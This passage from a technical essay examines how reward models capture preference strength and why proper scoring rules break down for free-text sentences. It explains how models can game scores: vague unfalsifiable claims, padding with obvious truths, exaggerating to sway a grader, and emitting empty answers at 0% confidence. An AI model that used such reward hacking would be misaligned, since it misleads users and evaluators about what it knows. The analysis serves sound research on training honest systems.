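The scaled loss gives both corrections the same gap because m multiplies the loss equally for majority and dissenting votes and cancels out. Scaling can still help a reward model of limited capacity, which will fit the medical pair more closely when it can't fit both. The margin loss roughly adds the grade to the log-odds. Only squared error keeps the three-to-one ratio, which comes from the developer's decision to number the grades 1, 2 and 3. "Much better" also may not mean the same thing for a limerick as for a drug dose.

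The grades are also less reliable than the final dataset suggests. Agreement on the raw grades was 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair, then dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged near zero. Agreement rose to 0.88, mostly because this filtering removed the disagreements.

#### Training on both at once

Later work trained reward models on both choices and ratings. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave one network two outputs. One learned from choices through the pairwise loss, and the other learned ratings of several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, through squared error. They tested the reward model on prompts unlike its training data, where optimizing against a reward model often raises the reward without improving the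 answers. They scored the answers with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. By this measure, answers kept improving under the joint model, but got worse under one earlier method during reinforcement learning and under another as best-of-N selection drew on more candidates.

Joint training also let a 7-billion-parameter model outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline. This is a good reason to collect ratings, but the experiment doesn't isolate the value of knowing preference strength. The ratings also identified which quality was at fault, and that information alone could make a reward model harder to exploit.

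### Graded comparisons

Instead of adjusting the pairwise loss, a developer can start from a model of how people assign grades. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, suppose that a rater compares A with B by giving a grade x, positive if A is better and further from zero if the difference is larger. If the reward gap is g, the probability of the grade is proportional to

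f(x) × exp(x × g)

The distribution f describes the grades raters would give if the two answers were equally good, and choosing it determines the whole model. If f makes −1 and +1 equally likely and allows no other grades, the result is the Bradley-Terry model with gaps half the usual size. If f is a bell curve with a variance of 1, the best-fitting gap is the average grade, and fitting the model is the same as minimizing squared error. Whitfill and Slocum's loss therefore belongs to the same family.

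A slider from −1 to 1 falls in between. If raters are equally likely to choose any position when the answers are equally good, an average grade of 0.5 implies a gap of about 1.8, and an average of 0.9 implies a gap of about 10. When the average is near either end of the slider, the gap is as hard to estimate as it is from nearly unanimous votes. If a rater pushes the slider all the way for both the spelling fix and the medical correction, the grades also don't show which preference is stronger.

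Fageot and colleagues prove that, with a penalty on extreme scores, increasing the stated strength of a win always raises the winner's score. Adding a narrow win can still lower that score if the current scores predicted a clearer one. They also prove that when grades are bounded, a single comparison can have only a limited effect, which limits the harm from a misclick. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos to decide which ones it should recommend, uses such a model. Its volunteers answer the same question about every pair, so their grades plausibly share a scale. Raters of chatbot answers judge each pair against a different prompt, so applying the model to their grades requires assuming that the same f fits every prompt.

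### Quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* asks raters for less. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every level on a rating scale, and calculates the chance that A beats B by adding up, over all levels,

P(A is at this level) × P(B is at a lower level)

If A has a 70% chance of being at level 8 and a 30% chance of being at level 5, and B is certainly at level 6, then A wins 70% of the time.

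Training on choices alone does not give the levels any meaning. The paper proves that the objective keeps pushing chosen answers toward the top of the scale and rejected ones toward the bottom, just as the pairwise loss keeps widening gaps. The "good", "normal" and "bad" labels from section 3 fix this by training the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale, and only some of the training pairs need them.

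This extra step raised average accuracy across three benchmarks only slightly, from 68.5% to 68.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 67.6% to 68.6% for a larger one. But it lets a developer set a threshold for an acceptable answer, which a reward model trained only on comparisons doesn't provide. However, the levels measure quality rather than importance. A limerick that doesn't rhyme and advice to take a fatal dose can both be bad answers, and the step from bad to good is then the same size for both.

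### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Many developers avoid numerical ratings because they believe people are more consistent when they compare than when they rate. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this on German-to-English machine translations in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen people rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the same translations in pairs. Both groups judged some items twice. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

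| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with own earlier judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardized for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Raters agreed with each other about equally whether they were rating translations or comparing them. After the ratings were standardized to correct for people who rate everything high or low, agreement was slightly higher on ratings than on comparisons. Individual raters were more consistent when comparing, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Rewards learned from standardized ratings matched a measure of translation quality more closely than those learned from comparisons.

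Other studies favor comparisons. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites several in which human comparisons gave more robust rankings of texts than direct ratings did. The image experiment in section 3 also found somewhat higher agreement for choices.

When language models are the raters, whether ratings or pairwise comparisons work better depends on how the developer computes the rating. Licht and colleagues asked models to score political texts from 1 to 9 on qualities such as how negative a campaign ad was. The scores bunched on a few numbers, and comparisons did better. But when the researchers averaged all nine possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, ratings did as well as comparisons or better. They judged both methods against human comparisons, which should have favored the models' comparisons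 if anything.

The evidence for comparisons over ratings is modest and depends on the task. It doesn't justify assuming that ratings, especially standardized ones, are too noisy to use.

### Choices between lotteries

People can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another without naming a number, if they choose between options that involve chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this idea central to economics in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Suppose a rater likes answer A best, then B, then C. She can have B for certain, or a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 90%, the value she places on B is nine tenths of the way from C to A, and if she is indifferent when p is 10%, it is only one tenth of the way. She ranks the three answers the same in both cases, so the ranking can't distinguish them, as Section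 4 showed.

The same method can compare two prompts. Suppose a rater can have one of two models:

- The first always fixes the spelling error and always leaves the dangerous medical advice in place.
- The second never fixes the spelling error but corrects the medical advice with probability p.

If the values of answers to different prompts add up, the first model gains the value of the spelling fix and the second gains p times the value of the medical correction. A rater who is indifferent between them reveals that

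value of spelling fix = p × value of medical correction

To find p, the developer varies the probability from question to question. Suppose the rater prefers the second model at 50%, 10% and 2%, but the first at 0.5%. Then p lies between 0.5% and 2%, so the medical correction is worth between 50 and 200 times as much as the spelling fix. The developer could not learn this ratio from any number of ordinary comparisons on the two prompts.

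This works if the rater's preferences satisfy the axioms that Whitfill and Slocum also use. The crucial axiom is independence: if she prefers one option to another, she must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of some third option. The axioms suit this purpose because a language model that varies its answers is a lottery over answers to each prompt. But people often violate independence. They also tend to give too much weight to small probabilities, which are needed to compare a trivial improvement with a vital one. The questions are also unfamiliar and slow to answer, and the rater has to understand what is at stake on both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum list lottery choices as future work.

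### Comparisons across prompts

A simpler way to connect prompts is to have raters compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. Sun and colleagues, whose simulations in section 2 favored this method, also analyze how it affects label accuracy.

Sun and colleagues give an example in which the quality of answers to a prompt follows a bell curve and raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. When the curve has a variance of 1, about 67.5% of labels are correct. If average quality also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, comparisons across prompts behave as if the variance were 2, and 72.5% of labels are correct. Sun and colleagues prove that comparisons across prompts are on average at least as accurate as comparisons within a prompt for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked distributions.

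More accurate labels don't necessarily measure strength. Judging a good poem better than mediocre tax advice mostly helps fix the zero point of each prompt's scale, which training doesn't need (section 4). But comparisons across prompts constrain the gaps between answers when the answers to different prompts interleave. If a rater places both versions of the misspelled text above the dangerous medical advice and below the correct advice, the spelling gap must be smaller than the medical one.

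A more direct approach is to ask raters which of two improvements matters more. *ResponseRank* cites Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet's 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, a complete ordering of the differences between values determines the values, up to the choice of zero and unit. A rater can therefore supply cardinal information without stating a number, provided she can judge whether fixing the poem matters more than fixing the tax advice.

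### Response times

Response times also carry information about preferences, since people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference, and recording them takes almost no effort. With noisy choices alone, an analyst can infer which option a person prefers only by assuming something about the distribution of errors, as section 3 described. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show that if the response times satisfy a simple condition, the analyst can infer the preference whatever that distribution is. According to the 2018 working version of the paper, standard models from both economics and psychology always satisfy the condition. However, the result doesn't show how much better the preferred option is.

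Recovering the size takes a more specific model. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A rater's impression starts at zero and drifts toward the better answer at a speed equal to the reward gap, while random noise pushes it back and forth. When it reaches +a or −a, the rater chooses. Setting a to 1 gives

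reward gap = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / average decision time

The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with gaps half the usual size. The times add most when nearly everyone agrees:

| Reward gap | Share choosing the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2.3 | 99% | 0.43 |
| 4.6 | 99.99% | 0.22 |

A developer using only votes would need a few hundred comparisons to tell the last two rows apart, because dissent is rare in both. The average response time, however, falls by half from one row to the next. The earlier paper *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found that response times help most when preferences are strong.

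Under this model, the ratio also avoids the problem of unequal error. If the spread of the noise differs between prompts, both the choices and the times change, but the spread cancels in the ratio. This leaves the reward gap divided by a, which represents the rater's caution. Gaps on different prompts are then comparable if raters are equally cautious across prompts. People may well take more care over a medical question, which would make an important difference look small.

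Speed also depends on how obvious a difference is. A rater can spot a spelling error at once, but may have to read two medical answers closely before choosing. The model would treat the quick choice as the stronger preference. Researchers also have to subtract reading time from the total response time. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat reading time as constant for images, but that for text it may depend on what the rater has to read. They designed their method to tolerate moderate errors in the estimated times, and it outperformed training on choices alone in tests on synthetic data and image preferences.

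*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same drift-diffusion model to a different problem, adapting to a new rater from a few examples in a model's input. It proves that choices alone aren't always enough for this, and that adding response times can make it work. The proof assumes that raters' decisions follow the drift-diffusion model.

*ResponseRank* makes weaker assumptions. It groups comparisons, for example by rater, and assumes only that faster choices within a group reflect stronger preferences. Its loss trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses when the choice was faster. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as the pairwise loss to reach the same accuracy.

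Response times did not help on real text when tested on MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. The paper suggests that the times were uninformative because workers also had to state how strong their preferences were and give reasons. The same method can use other signals in place of time. With the workers' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference, accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark was 0.6 percentage points higher than with the pairwise loss, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). With the number of workers who agreed, accuracy was 3.0 points higher. But agreement among raters estimates the choice probability, so the signal that worked best measured how often an answer wins rather than how much better it is.

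## Why scoring rules do not carry over to ordinary sentences

A developer may also want a language model to write what it believes, with the confidence it has. The scoring rules in section 1 achieve this for stated probabilities, but attaching a number to a sentence like the one about the new bridge is not enough to score it.

### Four conditions

Section 1 worked out the expected Brier penalty for a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If she believes p and states q, it is

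(q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

This is lowest at q = p, but the argument relies on four conditions:

1. Somebody fixes the question before she reports.
2. Her report gives a probability.
3. The wording of her report doesn't affect the outcome.
4. Somebody observes the outcome.

The score compares a stated probability, q, with an observed outcome, so it needs both. The other two conditions keep p constant. If she can change the question, or influence the outcome by how she writes, she may be able to lower her penalty by changing p instead of stating what she believes.

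Ordinary sentences fail these conditions in different ways:

| Sentence | Fixed question? | Probability? | Outcome independent of wording? | Observed outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It will rain in San Francisco tomorrow" | Nearly | No | Yes, given a place and an amount | Yes |
| "The economy will face challenges" | No | No | No | Yes, but every outcome fits |
| "This essay is well argued" | Only with an agreed standard | No | Only if the claim doesn't sway the judge | Only as somebody's verdict |
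| "You should apologize" | No | No | Disputed | No |

The rain sentence comes closest, because it is fairly clear what would make it true, and a rain gauge can check whether it rained. But the sentence doesn't show whether the writer is 60% or 99% sure, and it leaves open whether a drizzle in one neighborhood counts as rain.

The sentence about the economy names no measure, threshold or date, so no published figure would make it false. Teachers can agree on a marking scheme for essays, but they will only ever observe somebody's judgment. "You should apologize" is harder still, since philosophers disagree about whether such sentences describe facts at all. If the user apologizes and her friend forgives her, we learn that the apology worked but not whether she owed it.

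### Choosing the reading afterwards

Suppose a grader waits to see what happens before deciding what a sentence meant. An analyst believes there is a 30% chance of a recession next year. The grader treats a flat statement as a claim of 100%, and uses the Brier score:

| Report | Penalty after a recession | Penalty without one | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a 30% chance of a recession" | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
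| "There will be a recession" | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| "There will be no recession" | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| "The economy will face challenges" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a recession comes, the grader assumes it is the challenge the analyst meant. If not, the grader can point to rising rents or weak exports instead. The vague sentence therefore counts as true in every outcome and gets a perfect score, while the informative forecast gets 0.21. The vague sentence also gets a perfect log score. A language model trained on such scores would learn to write sentences that no outcome could refute.

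A stricter grader doesn't solve the problem. "The economy will do well" might mean that output grows by more than 2% or that unemployment falls. Suppose the analyst gives each a probability of 60%, and gives 40% to both happening. A charitable grader accepts the sentence if at least one happens, which has a probability of 80%, while a hostile grader accepts it only if both do. If the analyst attaches a probability to her sentence, she does best to state 80% for the charitable grader and 40% for the hostile one, though she believes 60% on either reading.

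### Choosing which questions to answer

Even if every sentence had one agreed reading, a writer would still choose what to write about. A forecaster who gives an event probability p can expect a Brier penalty of at least p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A forecaster with a fixed list of questions can't avoid the hard ones, but someone writing about a new bridge can leave out how much traffic it will carry and say that it crosses a river. A proper scoring rule rewards stating one's actual belief on each question, but it doesn't reward choosing questions that readers care about.

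How the developer combines the penalties also matters. If the developer adds them, no text can score better than a blank page. If the developer averages them, padding improves the score. A text with two claims that each have an expected penalty of 0.21 can lower its average to 0.042 by adding eight obvious truths. In *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards that AI systems should meet, Owain Evans and colleagues warn that dividing the number of falsehoods by the number of claims would reward systems for making many obviously true claims. They suggest combining several measures. Since a system that never makes a statement is trivially truthful, they also want developers to aim for informative answers.

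A developer can partly fix this by rewarding improvement over a baseline forecast, b. The reward is the baseline's penalty minus the writer's, so a writer who states her belief p expects to earn (p − b)². An obvious truth earns almost nothing because its baseline probability is already near 100%, and silence earns nothing. If the baseline probability of a claim is 50% and the writer believes it is 90%, she expects to earn 0.16 by saying so. However, the developer needs a baseline for every claim anyone might make. A writer could also earn the reward repeatedly by rewording the same claim, or earn it with surprising facts that readers don't want.

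### Next-word prediction

Developers already train language models with a strictly proper scoring rule. In the first stage of training, the model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next word or word piece. The loss is the log score of the one that actually follows. All four conditions hold: the question is always which word comes next, the model gives probabilities, and the text already exists, so the prediction can't change it. But the score measures how well the model predicts what people write, whether or not it is true.

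*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the expected score is best when the model's probabilities match those of the text collection. Suppose that 70% of the texts containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". If nothing else in the text helps predict the next word, the best model gives "Sydney" a probability of 30%, even if the rest of its training data makes clear that the capital is Canberra. If the model samples words at these probabilities, it will state without qualification in three answers out of ten that the capital is Sydney. Its uncertainty is visible only across many answers, since no single answer mentions it.

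Replacing the log score with another strictly proper rule wouldn't change this, because all strictly proper rules have the same optimum. The log score became standard because it depends only on the probability of the text that occurred. When there are more than two possible outcomes, no other kind of proper rule has this property. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities of all the texts that didn't occur, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 words, there are more than 10⁹⁰ possible texts of twenty words.

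Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the other rules to one word at a time. When they trained models from scratch on translation and summarization, the models trained with the log score learned fastest and performed best, while those trained with the Brier score performed worst. Using the Brier or spherical score only for later fine-tuning improved the models' writing, including that of LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They judged translations and summaries mainly by overlap with reference texts, so the gains don't show that the models became better at stating what they believe.

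A trained model's probabilities are also a poor way to grade answers. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, point out that such scores rank "I don't know" below incorrect answers, because the phrase is rare in the data. It is rare because people who don't know an answer usually write nothing. Suppose 60% of texts answer a hard question correctly, 39% give the same wrong answer and 1% say "I don't know". The log penalty is then 0.9 for the wrong answer and 4.6 for "I don't know".

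Wording also distorts the grades. If the correct answer has ten equally common wordings and the wrong answer has only one, each correct wording has a probability of 6% and ranks far below the wrong answer, which has 39%. Wu and Hartline say that RLHF has resolved the problem with "I don't know" but is open to manipulation. They treat both points as known and don't test them.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

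The most reliable fix is to replace the sentence with a question and a rule, written in advance, for deciding the answer. For example, if the question is "Will the downtown San Francisco weather station record at least one millimeter of rain tomorrow?", the forecaster only has to give a probability, and all four conditions hold. Forecasting contests and training on questions with checkable answers both work this way.

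But few sentences can be turned into forecasting questions without changing what they mean. "The economy will face challenges" could become "Will output shrink in at least two quarters next year?", but many other questions would fit it equally well, and the writer committed to none of them. "You should apologize" might become "If she apologizes, will her friend be speaking to her in a month?" That question is about only one consequence of apologizing, and a person can owe an apology that will do no good. If she doesn't apologize, nobody will learn the answer, so a forecast can't be scored.

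*Truthful AI* suggests a compromise for sentences that nobody has converted in advance. One person or program works out what a statement claims, and another decides whether those claims are true. This would make the judges more consistent, because they would all be judging the same claims, and make it easier to see how they reached a decision. An interpreter who doesn't know the outcome also can't adjust the reading to fit it. But the writer still chooses what to claim, and can choose a statement like "The economy will face challenges", which is true in every outcome even when it is interpreted faithfully.

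### Treating the grader's verdict as the outcome

Another repair replaces the question of whether a claim is true with whether a grader will accept it. The grader always gives a verdict, so there is always an outcome to score against. This is sound if the developer wants to predict verdicts, as Li and colleagues did when they trained judges to state the share of raters who would prefer an answer (section 2), but not if the developer wants to know whether the claim is true.

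Suppose the grader accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A writer who believes that a claim is true with probability p does best to state

0.9 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6 × p

The writer states 60% when she believes 50%, and 89% when she believes 99%. A developer who knows the grader's error rates can convert these figures back into her beliefs, but error rates vary by topic. If the grader accepts a popular myth 90% of the time, a writer who knows the myth is false gets the highest expected score by stating 90%.

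The grader also reads the text, so its wording can affect the verdict. Suppose the grader finds confident claims more persuasive, and accepts a claim stated with probability q with a probability of 0.3 + 0.5q. The expected Brier penalty is then

(0.3 + 0.5q) × (1 − q)² + (0.7 − 0.5q) × q² = 0.3 − 0.1q

The grader accepts 60% of claims stated with 60% confidence and 80% of claims stated with certainty. A writer who states 60% has therefore predicted the grader's verdicts exactly, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If she claims certainty instead, the penalty falls to 0.20. The Brier score thus rewards exaggeration even when her stated confidence is scored as a forecast of the grader's verdict.

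Better graders reduce these problems. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to have ample resources, to hear evidence from the AI system and its developers, and to mark many of their judgments as provisional. They also suggest several tiers of checks, in which quicker checks are used to predict what a thorough investigation would conclude. A writer would then do best by predicting the judgment of a careful panel rather than that of a hurried rater. But Evans and colleagues also note that if the system understands a topic better than its evaluators do, the evaluators must either penalize claims they can't verify or take them on trust, which lets the system lie freely.

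How much is lost by using a panel's verdict in place of the truth depends on the sentence. If "well argued" means that competent readers would find an essay convincing, the panel's verdict may be the best available measure of whether the essay is well argued. But a panel's vote on "You should apologize" shows only what its members think.

### Partial truth

A sentence can also be partly right. Suppose the grader gives "It will rain in San Francisco tomorrow" a truth value v, equal to the share of the city that gets rain. The Brier penalty for stating q is (v − q)², and its expected value is

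(q − average of v)² + variance of v

Under the Brier score, the best report is therefore the writer's expected value of v. There is still a single best report, but it is no longer the probability that something will happen.

This means that two very different beliefs can lead to the same report:

| Belief about tomorrow | Best report | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
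| Half the city is certain to get rain | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| An even chance of rain everywhere or nowhere | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

A city deciding how many drainage crews to put on standby would need to know which of the two beliefs the writer meant. The Brier penalty is lower for the first belief, but only because the outcome is more predictable. Under the log score, the expected penalties are the same. A developer could separate the two beliefs by asking for a second number, the expected value of v², which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Squared error elicits both numbers, though an ordinary sentence usually supplies neither. Together they give the variance, which cannot be elicited by itself with any loss (section 3).

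Letting graders score truth from 0 to 1 doesn't make empty sentences less attractive either. "The economy will face challenges" will score close to 1 whatever happens.

#### Ambiguous sentences

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each reading of an ambiguous statement and weighting each score by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest, but false if it means largest by volume. If 80% of listeners think of height and 20% of volume, the statement gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If the weights come from listeners, the grader cannot pick whichever reading suits the outcome.

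A clear claim with an 80% chance of being true, a time that was slightly off and a misleading choice of words can all get an accuracy score of 0.8. For a clear claim, accuracy is the probability that it is true. For a vague one, such as "It will happen around 2pm", accuracy is a looser measure of how close the claim came.

#### Counting degrees of falsehood

Evans and colleagues also point out that, if evaluators simply average accuracy over all claims, many half-truths can outweigh a clear lie. As one remedy, they suggest measuring how false a claim is by

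(1 − accuracy)^a

where a larger a gives more weight to serious falsehoods. Four claims with an accuracy of 0.75 add up to 1 when a is 1, as much as a single claim with an accuracy of 0. When a is 4, they add up to only 0.016, while the clear falsehood still counts as 1.

This is a sensible way to discourage serious lies, but it conflicts with eliciting probabilities. Suppose the grader defines accuracy as one minus the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Then only a = 2, which gives the Brier score, makes it best to state one's actual belief. With a = 1, the formula is the distance rule from section 1, which rewards claims of certainty. With a = 4, a forecaster who believes 70% does best to state 57%, and one who believes 99% does best to state 82%.

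Evans and colleagues want a minimum standard that AI systems can meet by declining to answer or admitting uncertainty. They don't present the formula as a proper scoring rule, and they treat calibration as a separate property to test. They also see a strong case for permitting any claim with suitable caveats, even a system's statement that the Earth seems flat to it but that almost every scientist disagrees. A writer is then safe if she hedges everything, whatever she believes. Evans and colleagues expect users' annoyance with constant caveats to limit this, but that pressure comes from the market for AI systems, not from the score.

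### Sentences that are neither true nor false

If sentences can be partly true, someone has to decide what value a borderline case should get. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, discusses a color patch halfway between red and orange, where many people feel there is no fact about whether it is red. Williams asks how strongly someone who knew everything would believe that the patch is red, and compares three answers: not at all, because the sentence isn't true; halfway, because it is half true; and fully, because it is both true and false.

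James Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* argues that beliefs which break the laws of probability are always less accurate than they could be. In an example from *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011), someone puts 60% on an event and 70% on its not happening. The Brier penalties for the two forecasts add up to 0.65 if the event happens and 0.45 if it doesn't. Changing the forecasts to 45% and 55% lowers the total in both cases, to about 0.61 and 0.41.

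*Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (Williams 2012) drops Joyce's assumption that every sentence is either true or false. If each truth status has a number between 0 and 1, then a person's credences should be weighted averages of the values that the sentences might have. If they aren't, some other set of credences is more accurate however things turn out. When every sentence is true or false, these averages are ordinary probabilities. Otherwise, the laws of probability can fail. For example, if borderline cases count as 0, someone who is certain that a patch of color is borderline red should give zero credence to both "It is red" and "It is not red".

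This result supports scoring partly true sentences, but it doesn't determine what value they should have. Williams, in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, considers a hidden patch that is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline. The best report for "The patch is red" is then

| Value of a borderline case | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| ½ | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |

With the same knowledge of the patch, a person should give a different report under each of the three conventions. Some philosophers reject all three. Williams mentions Tim Maudlin, who holds that a sentence that is neither true nor false gives no guidance about what to believe. If he is right, there is nothing to score such a sentence against.

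Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, raises a different objection, to Nicholas Smith's theory that a person's degree of belief in a sentence is its expected degree of truth. If Don is equally likely to have either of two heights, and "Don is tall" is 0.4 true at one and 0.8 true at the other, the theory gives a degree of belief of 0.6. Keefe imagines Bob and Cam looking at a man whose exact height they both know. Bob uses "tall" more generously than Cam, so he is readier to call the man tall. The theory still gives them the same degree of belief, because it uses the sentence's actual degree of truth and ignores their judgments of it.

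Keefe's objection concerns what people believe, and a scoring rule doesn't need a correct theory of that. But her example shows that if a rule scored partial truth, Bob and Cam would both do best to ignore how they use the word and report whatever value they expect the grader to assign. Scoring partial truth then has the same weakness as scoring the grader's verdict.

In the comments on the LessWrong post *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, one reader argues that vagueness can be a kind of uncertainty that remains even when someone knows every physical fact. On this view, "The patch is red" can have a probability without having a degree of truth. That may be a good account of vagueness, but it leaves a scoring rule without an outcome, because no observation can settle whether the patch is red if complete physical knowledge wouldn't.

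### Ranges of probability

A forecaster's confidence can be vague, as her words can. Someone who calls rain "fairly likely" may have no exact probability in mind, only a range such as 60% to 80%. Philosophers and statisticians call such beliefs imprecise probabilities. A forecaster could report a range instead of a single number, but the scoring rule would still have to give her a reason to report it truthfully.

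Simple rules for scoring probability ranges fail. If the grader uses whichever end of the range is closer to the outcome, a forecaster who always answers "0% to 100%" gets a perfect score. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider adding the width of the range as a penalty. Whether or not it rains, a range from 25% to 75% then gets a total penalty of 1/16 (squared error) + 1/2 (width), or about 0.56, while a flat 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster whose belief is accurately described by that range therefore scores better by reporting 50% instead.

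There is a proof that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number is strictly proper for ranges of probabilities. The Brier score shows why. Under it, an exact forecast x for the chance of rain has a penalty of (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it stays dry. Suppose some range has a penalty of A if it rains and B if it stays dry.

- If √A + √B is at least 1, some exact forecast costs no more than the range in either case. A forecaster with an imprecise belief then has no reason to report the range.
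- If √A + √B is less than 1, the range costs less than some exact forecast x in both cases. A forecaster who believes exactly x will then report the range instead.

In the example, √A + √B is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so an exact forecast does at least as well.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also found a way out, which uses two penalties and never combines them. They assume a cautious forecaster, who judges each report by the worst expected penalty across her range. The first penalty depends only on the lower end of the stated range, x. It is (1 − x)² if it rains and 1 + x² if it stays dry. If her belief runs from 60% to 80%, the worst case is a 60% chance of rain, and her expected penalty is

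x² − 1.2x + 1

which is lowest at x = 0.6. A second penalty elicits the upper end in the same way, and counts only when two reports tie on the first. Adding the two penalties together ruins the method. Someone who knows nothing and states a range from 0% to 100% gets a total of 2, but would get 1.5 by stating exactly 50%. This is awkward for training a language model, since standard methods work by lowering a single number.

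Philosophers disagree about what the theorem implies. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version to argue that two of Joyce's views are incompatible, namely that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational and that rational beliefs can be imprecise. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) instead aims to design scoring rules for imprecise forecasts, and considers cases where the forecaster and the person using the forecast can communicate.

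A developer can often avoid the problem by asking for the writer's single best estimate, but this loses information that a careful writer would include. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues distinguish a confident claim that something is exactly 72% likely from a tentative one. The confident claim implies that the writer has weighed the evidence and that readers have little reason to look further, while the tentative one encourages them to check other sources. The Brier score treats a doctor who says "about 50%" after reading twenty trials of a drug the same as one who says it after reading none.

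## Scoring stated confidence and the reader's forecast

A developer can let a model answer in free text and still get a number to score by having the model then state the probability that its answer is right. A grader compares the answer with a known correct one, and a scoring rule grades the stated probability. This still fails one of section 6's conditions, because the model chooses its answer and therefore how likely it is to be right. If only the stated probability is scored, the model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0%, and get a perfect score.

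### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Developers who train models on questions with known answers usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep that point and subtract a Brier penalty. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

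reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and 0 at 0%.

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p × (1 − p), as in section 6, so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p × (1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected score by stating q = p, which gives an expected score of p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. If it assigns 60% to Canberra and 40% to Sydney, its expected score is 0.36 for saying Canberra, 0.16 for saying Sydney and 0 for a deliberate error.

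#### Why the log score fails here

The log score is also strictly proper, but adding it to the point for correctness breaks the second incentive. An honest model's expected total score is then p + p × log p + (1 − p) × log(1 − p). Doubling the Brier penalty causes a milder version of the same problem.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier penalty | With double Brier penalty | With log penalty |
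|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the log penalty, a model that answers honestly and has an even chance of being right has an expected score of −0.19. It can get 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence, and this scores higher on average whenever an honest answer's chance of being right is below about 65%.

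Damani and colleagues prove that this happens when, at every stated confidence q, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the bonus for being right. Under the Brier score, the excess is 1 − 2q, which is never above 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Under the log score, it is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

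Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which a model sees a few draws from a five-way lottery and predicts the next one. The model may also answer −1 with a confidence of 0. A model trained with the log score answered −1 nearly every time and never made a correct prediction, while one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. The log score did not cause this failure on real questions. But when they dropped the point for correct answers and trained on the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero because the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

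#### Results

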